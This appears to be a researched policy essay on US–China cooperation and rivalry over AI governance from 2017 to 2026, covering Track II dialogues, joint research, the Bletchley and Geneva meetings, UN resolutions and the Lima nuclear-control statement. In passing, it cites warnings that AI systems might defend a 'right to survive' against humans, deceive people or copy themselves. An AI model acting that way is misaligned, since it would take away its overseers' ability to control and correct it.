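Rivalry is a plausible reason for Baidu's exit, but nobody has documented pressure from either government. Companies also cut small memberships in bad years, particularly when the benefits are vague. The exit matters mainly because Baidu was the only Chinese company taking part, so American companies were left to discuss standards of good practice without any of their Chinese competitors.

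### What the joint research papers show

Ordinary scientific collaboration was much larger than any of these dialogues. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries.

Bucknall and colleagues studied AI safety papers using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University. They took the papers with at least one author at an American institution and measured how often authors from each foreign country appeared on them. China has led on this measure since 2017, but most of the papers had no foreign co-author. A paper with both British and Chinese co-authors counts once for each country, so the national shares overlap. The researchers left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete.

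ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers published about 30,000 AI safety papers between 2017 and 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. About 40% of them (12,000) had American authors and 12% (3,600) had Chinese authors. Even if every paper with a Chinese author had also had an American one, which is very unlikely, joint work would have made up only 30% of the American total.

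These figures are rough. ETO used a very broad definition of safety and trained a machine-learning model to pick out the papers, which it warns sometimes selects the wrong ones. The figures also leave out papers published only in Chinese. In ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update that covers 2018 to 2023, the total rises to about 45,000 and the American share falls to 30%, while the Chinese share stays at 12%. Part of the change may come from revisions to the data.

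The broad definition matters more for the question of frontier AI risk. The prominent groups of papers that ETO found dealt with subjects such as data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable models. Few of these papers would have helped prevent a general-purpose system from escaping human control. But the data do show that, despite the rivalry, scientists in the two countries kept working together on making AI more reliable while their governments were not talking about it. Both sides would therefore have had people who could have advised an official working group.

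### Doubts about the dialogues, and the participants' replies

The most damaging criticism comes from Gregory Allen, who had seen the Chinese army refuse official talks. Writing for CSIS, he doubted that Chinese scholars could persuade the army to reconsider. He also wrote that China was earning credit abroad for its public appeals, and gave the example of Michael Wooldridge, an Oxford AI researcher who had cited the appeals in a book as an encouraging sign.

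R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, concedes much of this. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), he says that a Track II dialogue can never claim more access than an official one. He argues that it is valuable because experts can explore ideas that officials lack the time for, while both governments keep "total deniability". He describes the advantage fairly, but deniability is also a weakness, because a government that can disown everything said at a meeting has no need to act on any of it.

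A related worry is how close the Chinese participants were to the state. Fu had been a vice foreign minister, and in her more recent writing she credits Xi's thought on diplomacy with guiding China's approach to AI and blames Washington for the lack of cooperation. Many of the Americans were former officials too. Colin Kahl, formerly the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, has led the American delegation, according to Xu (2025) in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. But the Americans were freer to criticize their own government in public. The Chinese participants could probably say less that was new, though a professor with no official contacts would have known less about the army's thinking and had nobody to report to.

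The anonymous American official in DefenseScoop's account said that participants reported back by seeing former colleagues to "basically debrief over a beer", and hoped that the Chinese side did the same. So even a senior participant did not know whether the ideas reached Chinese decision-makers. The official also assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence on the Americans, and did not mind, since a spy's report might get their message to Beijing faster. Shanahan said he understood the scepticism and went to each meeting "with my eyes wide open".

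The dialogues also involved a small circle of people. Fu and John Allen led one dialogue, wrote the essays about it and appeared with Schmidt in Munich, and Triolo appears both in the National Committee's talks and as an expert on Baidu. A few well-connected people can build trust over several years, but much of the contact may end when they retire or fall out of favour. The Brookings project, however, continued after John Allen resigned from the institution in June 2022.

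Almost everything known about what the dialogues achieved comes from their participants or host institutions. The Brookings Institution writes that the experts managed to "puncture myths" about each other's use of AI, but it does not name any of these myths. It also reports a shared understanding that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, which became an official commitment in 2024. It is unclear whether the dialogue helped bring about that commitment.

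The less flattering accounts of the dialogues are easier to believe. The American official recalled that at one meeting on acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75%. When the Americans objected to a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked whether the result would be "One dead American?" He may have been joking. Ryan Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue since it began, says some of its meetings seemed to make no progress, while others suddenly made a good deal.

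## Was rivalry the cause, or did other things keep AI risk off the agenda?

Rivalry may have stopped the American and Chinese governments from talking about AI, but it did not stop experts from the two countries, who kept meeting through the worst years of the relationship. The usual argument is that once officials saw AI as a race, they had strong reasons to avoid working with the other country.

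### How a race could crowd out cooperation

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) wrote *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* in November 2017, four months after China published its AI plan. They considered both an actual race and mere talk of one, and worried that developers would cut corners on safety and governance and that conflict would become more likely.

If the winner of a race gains a lasting advantage, time spent on testing or negotiating limits helps the rival. An official who proposes joint safety work then has to show that it won't help the other side win, while nobody has to justify going faster. This can happen even without a real race, as long as officials believe there is one.

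American defence officials did adopt the language of an arms race. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), which rejects the label, quotes Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official. While asking for more investment in AI in 2018, he said that there might be an AI arms race "but we're not yet in it". By 2020 Will Roper, who ran acquisitions for the Air Force, was warning about falling behind in a "digital arms race with China".

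Technology companies used the idea of a race with China for their own purposes, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He wanted billions in government funding, and one official later concluded that the story was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that the United States would fall behind China if it restricted uses such as face recognition. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, describes the same habit across Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

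Rivalry can also do damage through mistrust. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) calls mistrust one of the biggest barriers to cooperation. The paper draws on a workshop its writers held in July 2019 with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Several participants had attended or knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organizers had excluded Chinese people. The paper also cites Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary of defence, who told his staff that many people talk about the threat from AI but "we want to be the threat". In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the head of policy planning at the State Department, called the contest with China "a fight with a really different civilization".

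ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues wanted cooperation to start early, before misunderstandings became entrenched. They worried that people who stopped meeting would misunderstand each other more, and that each misunderstanding would give them another reason not to meet.

Their diagnosis is more hopeful than the crowding-out claim, though. They think misunderstandings do more harm than real differences of values, and that people can agree on a practical measure without sharing the philosophy behind it. If so, contact could repair some of the damage while the rivalry continued. Their evidence about the closed meetings is also second-hand, and it concerns scholars and policy specialists, who were still meeting Chinese colleagues elsewhere.

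When a government treats a technology as a security matter, defence and intelligence officials may also push aside the science and foreign ministries that normally run international cooperation. Transformer reports that the Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Meanwhile, the science dialogue that the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted the State Department to lead never began.

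But the Pentagon is also the only American agency known to have asked China for talks on AI risk. The argument fits China better, where the army decided whether military AI could be discussed and the foreign ministry could not overrule it. That division of power existed long before talk of an AI race.

### The Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on AI is the best documented case of American officials turning an international AI body against China. In December 2018, Canada and France announced a panel to study the effects of AI (Simonite 2020, *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, WIRED). They planned to set it up through the G7 and modelled it on the UN's climate panel, which assesses the science for governments and suggests responses.

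A year later, the other six G7 countries supported the panel and the United States still refused. The panel's advice would not have been binding, but Lynne Parker, the White House's deputy chief technology officer, feared that it would be "too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD's work. Cédric O, France's digital affairs minister, tried to change American minds by arguing that Western countries needed common rules if they didn't want the Chinese model of using AI to control people.

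The United States dropped its boycott of the partnership in May 2020. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an extract from an article by chief technology officer Michael Kratsios, presents the partnership as a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) reports that Kratsios told Bloomberg the partnership would be an "important" check on China's approach. TNW's *US joins G7 AI alliance to counter China's influence* (2020) concluded that Washington had listened to the French warning.

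Kratsios had also negotiated a narrower role for the partnership before the United States joined. He told the Associated Press that the Americans had pressed hard to keep it from setting standards or making policy, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *US Joins International AI Panel*.

Dislike of regulation kept the United States out of this body for about a year and a half, and rivalry with China helped to bring it in. Without that rivalry, Washington might have kept refusing to join, which would have left the G7 with even less cooperation on AI.

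Rivalry made it harder to include China. Almost every government belongs to the climate panel, including China's, so an AI body modelled closely on it would have given American and Chinese scientists a shared place to assess AI. But Canada and France chose the G7 as the starting point before American officials presented the project as a counterweight, and Washington is not known to have blocked any invitation to China. The partnership is therefore good evidence that rivalry shaped the membership and purpose of AI bodies, but weak evidence that it destroyed a US–China project.

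### Whether officials were worried about frontier AI at all

The simplest alternative explanation is that hardly anyone in either government was thinking about frontier AI risk before ChatGPT came out. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials and leading experts about dangers such as AI-designed biological weapons or systems that escape human control. Every American statement it quotes dates from 2023 or 2024, including Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and a proposal by four senators for dealing with extreme risks.

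The first Chinese statements came a little earlier, but from scholars. In 2020 Fang Binxing, a network security expert, warned that AI systems that came to defend a "right to survive" might fight humans. The official Chinese texts on the list appeared in 2023 and 2024. Under one of them, providers of generative AI should be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves.

Wasil and Durgin say their search was not systematic, and people collecting quotations in 2024 will find more from the past year than from 2019. But Wasil and Durgin were looking for the kind of official concern that talks would have required, and their list contains none from the United States before 2023.

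Transformer reports an important exception, which is that fear of a rival reaching AGI first was part of the thinking behind the Biden administration's policy of containing China. That policy led to the chip controls of October 2022. Citing Wired, Transformer traces the work on the controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had earlier studied threats to humanity's survival at Oxford University. Concern about AGI spread among senior officials only after ChatGPT.

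If this account is right, a few American officials understood frontier risk before most of their colleagues did, and they worked to deny China chips. That would be the best available example of rivalry crowding out cooperation on frontier AI, because people who might have proposed talks were busy with containment. But the example depends on journalists' reports of private motives, and nobody has shown that anyone in the group considered talks with Beijing and dropped the idea because of the rivalry.

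Lack of concern therefore explains most of the gap in cooperation on frontier AI before 2023, but much less of the gap on military AI. The Pentagon was worried enough about accidents to ask for a dialogue, and China had submitted papers on the subject to the United Nations.

### American dislike of rules, and the argument over venues

The Trump administration resisted AI regulation at home as well as abroad. In January 2020, while it was holding out against the other G7 countries, it issued principles for federal agencies that called for as little government interference as possible, according to *White House Favors a Light Touch in Regulating AI* (Knight, 2020). It also opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, as the Biden administration later did.

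Opposition to regulation is hard to separate from the race argument. When Zuckerberg warned senators about Chinese competitors, he was defending his company against regulation it would presumably have disliked anyway. If opposition to rules came first and China was a convenient reason to give, a milder rivalry would have taken away a good argument without changing what the opponents wanted. It is hard to tell from speeches how many officials believed the argument and how many were only using it.

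Dislike of rules is a good explanation for the lack of binding agreements, but it can't explain the lack of talks, which commit nobody to anything. A working group on accidents, for example, would have placed no burden on American companies.

Washington and Beijing also disagreed about where governments should discuss AI. China generally favours the United Nations, where many developing countries support it. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which Wasil and Durgin quote, supported discussions within the UN framework about an international institution to govern AI. American officials preferred groups of democracies and forums in which companies have a voice, and the United States had left UNESCO before the agency began its work on AI. When Kratsios defended the Global Partnership in 2020, he complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards on face recognition and surveillance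 at the United Nations.

The dispute over who should run global AI governance continues. In June 2026, as the G7 met in France without China, Chinese foreign minister Wang Yi called for a global AI cooperation organization open to every country, according to Quartz (2026). This dispute helps to explain why no worldwide institution exists, and rivalry has clearly made it worse. But the US and Chinese governments held their first official AI talks in 2024 without settling it, so it does not explain why they held no bilateral talks earlier.

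### The pandemic

COVID-19 stopped most diplomatic travel in 2020 and took up officials' attention, but it cannot explain why AI risk stayed off the agenda from 2017 to 2019. The difficulty of meeting in person also explains little, because both the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the first Biden–Xi summit went ahead by video.

The pandemic did more harm as a source of grievances. In his May 2020 article, Kratsios wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was reportedly using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the virus, and that it was giving people colour codes that decided who could leave home. On the day the G7 ministers agreed to launch the partnership, they also promised to work more closely on COVID-19 research. The White House announced that an American computing consortium would share data and resources with partners in Europe and Britain. The shared emergency produced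 technical cooperation, but in this case only among allies.

### What China wanted

Gregory Allen's account of the Pentagon's failed requests suggests that China's own preferences mattered. The Chinese army had also avoided talks on nuclear strategy for years before 2017. A weaker military power often has good reason to keep quiet about its forces, because a stronger opponent could use what it learns to find and destroy them. On this reading, Beijing would probably have refused talks on military AI even if nobody in Washington had mentioned an AI race.

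Whether that counts as crowding out depends on which rivalry is meant. The general military rivalry between the two countries, including the dispute over Taiwan, almost certainly made the Chinese army less willing to talk. The newer contest over AI, with its blacklists and chip controls, is a poorer explanation because the army's refusal fits a much older habit. Many versions of the crowding-out claim are about this newer contest.

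Chinese civilian officials may simply have had other interests. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. In his view, China's recent AI+ plan, which does not mention AGI, follows the same thinking as its policy of six years earlier. A government that saw AI mainly as a tool for industry and administration had little reason to seek talks with a rival about losing control of it.

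### What the United States agreed with its allies

If rivalry was the main obstacle to governing frontier AI, the United States should have made more progress with countries that were not its rivals. Before 2023 it had no known agreement on frontier AI risk with Britain, Japan, Canada or the European Union. The OECD principles were general, and the United States had insisted that the Global Partnership would not make policy.

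The allies then moved quickly. In 2023 the G7 began a joint process on advanced AI, and Britain founded an AI Safety Institute with £100 million over two years. In 2024 the United States, Britain and several other countries agreed to form a network of such institutes to share information about what models can do and how risky they are. Wasil and Durgin note that China was not part of that agreement.

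Before 2023 the United States had no agreement on frontier AI with its allies or its rivals, so rivalry isn't needed to explain the lack of one with China. This counts heavily against the crowding-out claim for frontier AI. After 2023 a difference between allies and rivals became visible, which suggests that rivalry limited cooperation on frontier AI more once governments cared about it.

The comparison works less well for other kinds of AI governance. The United States already discussed ordinary civilian AI with its allies at the OECD and, from 2020, in the Global Partnership on AI, and it also had a defence partnership on AI. China belonged to none of them. Rivalry and the difference in political systems are much more plausible reasons for that gap, although they are hard to separate, since American officials cited Chinese surveillance as a reason for working with democracies.

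The comparison with allies is close to useless for military accidents, because confidence-building measures matter most between states that fear each other. The United States did not need a hotline with Britain to stop a false alarm from turning into a war. The absence of such measures among allies therefore does not show that nobody wanted them.

### Why talks opened after the chip controls

Rivalry did not ease before the official talks began. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts four expansions under Biden of the chip controls first imposed in 2020. One came in October 2023. The next month, both countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and Biden and Xi agreed to official talks on AI, about thirteen months after the October 2022 controls. China later co-sponsored an American resolution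 on AI at the United Nations, and in November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Rivalry over AI does not seem to have been enough to prevent talks. The United States and China had no talks on AI in 2019, but in late 2023 they agreed to hold them, even though by then they had more reason to resent each other over AI. The obvious change in between was that ChatGPT had made officials pay attention to the technology.

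Defenders of the crowding-out claim can answer that political relations had improved even though the technology dispute continued. China had suspended several military and civilian contacts in August 2022, and early in 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. By November the two leaders wanted a successful summit, and AI was something they could agree on. On this view, talks can begin only when relations allow them, so a crisis can delay them by months or longer.

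That is probably right about the delay, and it may explain why the decision came in late 2023 rather than that spring. It is less convincing for the whole period, because relations were good enough for high-level meetings in 2017, a trade agreement in January 2020 and a video summit in November 2021, and neither side is known to have used any of them to propose regular talks on AI. The lack of talks was at least partly due to a lack of interest in the subject.

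The statement on nuclear weapons shows that interest alone was not enough either. American officials worked for "a couple of years" to get China to make one, according to ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, which would put the start in about 2022. It took that long even though neither side had to give up any weapons. Something still slowed cooperation on military questions after both governments had started to take AI seriously, and mutual suspicion is the obvious candidate.

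Siddiqui and colleagues also offer some support for the idea that values were not the main obstacle. They compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, including strong overlap on transparency. However, they gathered the documents in April 2024 and chose mostly texts from 2023 or later. The study shows that the two sides had plenty to discuss once they were talking, but it provides little evidence about 2019.

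### Nuclear safety in the Cold War

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the safety of the nuclear weapons they aimed at each other. The standard example is the permissive action link, a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), Washington shared the technology with Moscow to reduce the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch. Locks on Soviet weapons would make Americans safer by preventing a rogue officer from firing a missile at them.

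The United States and the Soviet Union also worked together on verification. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested methods of measuring each other's nuclear explosions. The experiment helped arms control agreements move forward. In Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, Ó hÉigeartaigh points to the Pugwash conferences, a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers. American and Soviet scientists exchanged views there throughout the Cold War, even when their governments seemed far from trusting each other.

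So intense rivalry need not prevent cooperation on safety, and can even give each side a reason for it, which refutes the strongest form of the crowding-out claim. But RAND finds that earlier meetings between specialists made the Soviet cooperation possible, and that the lack of such meetings hindered sharing the locks with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances favoured it. By the same reasoning, years without official talks on AI would make later talks harder, whatever had caused the gap.

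The history of US–China nuclear cooperation is less encouraging than the Soviet example. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) says that cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s and describes China as a latecomer eager to learn from the United States. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) reports that Stanford University ran technical projects with Chinese nuclear experts on threats such as nuclear terrorism from 2014 to 2020. That work therefore continued into the first years of the AI rivalry.

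Official cooperation fared worse. In 2016 the two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Ten years later, NTI (2026) writes that strategic competition "has derailed official engagement on nuclear security", while experts continue to meet at the same centre. NTI organizes these meetings, so it has an interest in their importance. Still, a working official channel existed, and an organization close to it blames rivalry for its collapse. That kind of evidence is missing for AI, but the nuclear case makes it quite believable that if the governments had founded a US–China working group on AI safety in 2016, it would also have broken down.

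Nuclear locks are a poor model for AI in one important respect. Many methods for making AI safer can also make it more useful, whereas a better lock does not make a bomb more powerful. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers and developers train it to produce higher-rated answers. The method can teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or to repeat Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can help hackers can serve as training material for a hacking model. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that lack advanced chips.

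Even a device meant only for safety can increase risk. American officials decided not to share nuclear weapon locks with Pakistan partly because they feared Pakistan would then keep its weapons closer to launch. Similarly, an army that trusts its AI more may use it in more dangerous places.

RAND argues that even if Chinese researchers would discover most of these methods anyway, a lead of a few months could matter if progress becomes very fast. It recommends that the two countries discuss risk management and accident reporting, but not technical details. The danger of helping a competitor is therefore a reasonable argument against some joint research, but a weak one against the talks the Pentagon had asked for, because each side could have described its safety procedures without handing over any software.

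The nuclear and AI cases differ in two other ways that matter for the years before 2023. Governments owned the nuclear weapons and the laboratories that built them, while private companies develop most advanced AI. The world had also seen what a nuclear bomb could do, and American and Soviet leaders had come close to war over Cuba. By 2022, no comparable event had frightened governments about general-purpose AI.

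### Recent arguments about rivalry and deadlock

Chatham House, a London think tank, recently argued that competition between the United States and China has brought discussions on global AI governance "to a standstill", and that serious rules may come only after a crisis. But it also describes three other barriers: international institutions lack the power to enforce rules, companies have far more money and technical knowledge than regulators, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts.

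Some of the reasons it gives for the deadlock would apply without any rivalry. The United States is home to many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it has little to gain from a treaty that limits them. China will not let outsiders inspect its companies' models and training methods. Both are obstacles to agreements that require inspections, but much smaller obstacles to exchanging information or setting up a hotline.

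Chatham House is also describing conditions that developed after the period in question. It cites an estimate that the largest cloud computing companies will spend $527 billion on facilities and equipment in 2026. Nobody was spending on that scale in 2019, and the companies had much less to lose from talks.

Critics of the race idea make almost the opposite argument, that talk of deadlock helps to produce it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at Cambridge, published a collection of essays against treating AI as a zero-sum contest. Transformer goes further and calls the idea of a race to AGI largely a projection of American hopes and fears onto China. It relies partly on a forthcoming paper that its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote with others, so it does not independently confirm his earlier warnings.

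Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes differing views on how much of the danger comes from racing. Brundage, a specialist in AI policy, thinks racing drives developers to cut corners. Kreps, a political scientist, puts more weight on the long and ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments will not know how capable their rivals' systems are. If she is right, rivals have a reason to talk, because talks can reduce their uncertainty about each other.

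Transformer's best evidence that race rhetoric harms cooperation is recent. In July 2025, Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant pointed out that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. In 2026, conservatives attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for appearing with two Chinese scientists at an event on AI cooperation. In both cases, the rhetoric made cooperation harder for people who already wanted it. Before 2023, far fewer people wanted it, at least on frontier AI.

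Even now the effect has limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in response to the Sanders event that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. Within days, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official talks on AI and that Bessent would lead them.

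## What did the agreements of 2023 to 2026 take from the earlier contacts?

Bessent was to lead a second attempt at official talks on AI. Biden and Xi had first agreed to such talks in November 2023. Over the next year their governments held one meeting, co-sponsored two UN resolutions and promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. People who took part in the earlier contacts have claimed some credit for these steps. Their claims are hard to check because negotiators seldom explain where their ideas came from, and because by 2023 most documents on AI used much the same vocabulary.

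### Bletchley and the decision to hold talks

On 1 November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on AI safety at a summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. The signatories warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable general-purpose models, whether people misused them or failed to control them, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

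The Bletchley Declaration was the first text on frontier AI risk that both the United States and China endorsed. The G20 principles of 2019 covered foreseeable misuse but not loss of control. The declaration shares some vocabulary with them, such as "human-centric" and "trustworthy", but by then these words appeared almost everywhere, and it names neither the G20 principles nor UNESCO's recommendation.

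Bletchley resembled the G20 more in how the agreement was reached. A third country again held the chair and circulated the draft, and the result was not binding. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had invited China over objections from within his own party. The method also had limits, as China was not part of the smaller group of governments that agreed with leading AI companies on the second day on testing new models before release.

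Two weeks later, on 15 November, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems through talks between the two governments. The Chinese side listed a government dialogue on AI among the results. The two leaders also agreed to restore the military contacts that China had cut in August 2022.

Several people from the unofficial contacts, including Fu Ying, had been asking for this for years. Henry Kissinger had also taken part in those contacts and had met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* urging the two presidents to discuss AI when they met.

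The proposal was ready when the presidents wanted it, and the unofficial dialogues deserve some credit for that. But the dialogues do less to explain the subject the presidents chose. The early Track II meetings dealt with weapons, and a few days before the Woodside summit the *South China Morning Post* reported that Biden and Xi would promise to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. They made no such promise and agreed instead to talk about advanced AI systems, which ChatGPT had brought to their attention and which the experts in those dialogues had hardly discussed before 2023.

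### The Geneva meeting

It took six months to arrange the talks. They lasted one day, 14 May 2024, in Geneva.

Two technology specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American delegation. The Chinese leader, Yang Tao, instead managed relations with the United States as head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator came with him, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not list the army, which had refused to discuss military AI with the Pentagon.

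At the meeting, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their access to technology and repeated that the United Nations should be the main forum. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another round.

Ryan Hass, a member of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, later called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on a Brookings podcast. He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. Hass was not in government in 2024, so his account is presumably second-hand, but it fits the two readouts.

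His criticism also bears on how much the officials had learned from the experts. The Track II teams had learned over the years that they used the same words for different things, but they published their glossaries only in August 2024, three months after Geneva. Sun and Liu, the Tsinghua scholars, count such dialogues as groundwork for Geneva. The dialogues may have made the two governments more willing to meet, but the officials arrived knowing very little about what the other side had come to discuss.

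### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The two governments had more success at the UN General Assembly in New York. On 21 March 2024 the Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, with China among more than 120 co-sponsors. On 1 July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop and use AI, which the United States co-sponsored along with more than 140 countries in all.

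Both texts are non-binding and leave out military AI. The American text defines trustworthy systems as, among other things, human-centric, explainable and respectful of human rights and privacy. All of this resembles the G20 principles and the UNESCO recommendation, but again the resemblance does not show which sources the drafters used.

The origins of the Chinese resolution are clearer, since it refers to the American one by number and reuses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States supported it even though it calls for a "non-discriminatory business environment", which many readers took as a complaint about export controls.

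In 2019 the two countries had needed Japan to bring them a text that other governments had already agreed on. This time each wrote its own text and accepted the other's, which was a small diplomatic advance even though the commitments were no stronger. China probably found it easier to sponsor an American text at the United Nations, its preferred venue, than it would have in a group made up only of democracies.

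### Who can claim the Lima statement?

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that both countries should weigh the risks of military AI and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". Both governments published these points in nearly the same words. They were the first specific points about AI and weapons that the two countries had agreed on outside a UN meeting.

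The White House readout is unusual in listing what the agreement built on. It mentions the "candid and constructive dialogue on AI", which must mean Geneva, and the two UN resolutions. It does not mention the G20, UNESCO or any unofficial dialogue. Governments rarely thank private experts in a readout, so the omission proves little. But neither government acknowledged building on anything from before March 2024.

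The principle that humans should control nuclear launch decisions, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima, may have come from the Track II talks. At a public event in January 2025, recorded in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Colin Kahl said that this area of agreement had "come to light" in those talks and that he was proud the two presidents had "endorsed this principle." He did not say when the experts had agreed on it or that they had caused the presidents to endorse it.

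The American government had taken up the principle well before Lima, and other texts had proposed or adopted versions of it.

| Date | Source | What humans must control | Does it reach the systems that warn of an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI | The authorization to use nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |
| July 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
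| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | All actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision | Yes |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not explicitly |

The principle was already American policy, so the commission did not invent it either. The commission contributed a plan for pressing Russia and China to match that policy, and the Biden administration followed the plan closely. Jason Matheny, one of the commissioners, joined the White House staff in spring 2021 and could have brought the idea with him. Nobody has shown that he did, and officials who already held the policy might have thought of the same plan without him.

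The published record of the Track II talks does not show an earlier agreement on nuclear launch. None of the shared points that John Allen reported in December 2020 dealt specifically with it, so the experts probably agreed later, perhaps after the American commission published its report.

Kahl's career may be the best clue to how the idea spread. He was the Pentagon's top policy official when the United States made its two commitments in 2022, and his office was responsible for the Nuclear Posture Review. After leaving government in 2023, he took over the American delegation to the Track II talks. He and his colleagues could easily have conveyed an American principle to the Chinese experts, who could then have passed it on in the summaries their institution sent to government departments. On that account, the dialogue was useful in helping to deliver an American position but did not originate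 it.

At the same event Andrew Forrest, whose foundation pays for the dialogue, went further, saying that the progress on human control of nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". This is hard to believe, because the teams published two glossaries, with largely different definitions, only three months before Lima, and American officials had been working towards the statement since about 2022.

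Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, explained its purpose more carefully. As he understands the nuclear precedent, good norms first took shape between the two superpowers and then spread to other countries. He hoped AI norms would do the same and saw some evidence that they had. The nuclear promise is a poor example of this pattern, because three Western allies adopted it first and China joined more than two years later.

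The norm also did not spread easily among countries friendly to the United States. In February 2023 the State Department proposed a declaration on military AI that included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. The version that dozens of countries had endorsed by that November omitted the sentence.

The call to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", in the last sentence of the Lima statement, most likely came from the Chinese side. China's 2021 position paper for the UN weapons talks urged countries to do the same in the same words, which American officials rarely used. The statement looks like a trade in which China accepted an American sentence about nuclear weapons and the United States accepted a Chinese one about military AI in general.

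The text the two presidents agreed in Lima is narrower than the commitment the United States made with Britain and France in 2022. If a Chinese leader ordered a launch because of a false alarm from an early-warning system, the accident Gregory Allen feared, China would still have kept its promise, because a human made the decision. The 2022 wording would at least have applied to the warning system, because the system's report informs the decision. It is unclear which side wanted the shorter version.

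On the public evidence, most of the credit belongs to officials. The Biden administration kept pressing its request after China suspended separate arms control talks in July 2024 over US arms sales to Taiwan. Xi decided when to agree and has not explained why. The Track II dialogue probably made the idea more familiar in Beijing. It may have done more, but there is no public Chinese account of how the leadership reached its decision.

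### Two years without a second round

After Sullivan visited Beijing in August 2024, the Chinese side said the governments would hold a second round of AI talks at a suitable time, but they had not done so when Biden left office in January 2025. Under Trump, the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration that February, which China signed. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, Xi named AI as one of several promising fields for cooperation, but they announced no AI talks.

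The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, one of the few regular contacts that continued, had held eleven rounds by January 2025. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who had taken part from the start, said at a Brookings event that it had met its original aim of building understanding among the experts. She also said that US–China tension had limited its progress, and that falling trust and fierce competition over technology made confidence-building measures less certain.

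Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume an official dialogue. Hass pointed out that they knew they would meet again in Washington in September, which put pressure on both governments to have progress to report. He wanted officials to agree on an agenda before they met. According to Hass, the most pressing subjects were AI-assisted hacking and threats to critical infrastructure. R. David Edelman, his colleague in the dialogue, added the danger that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons, and said the Chinese experts shared this worry.

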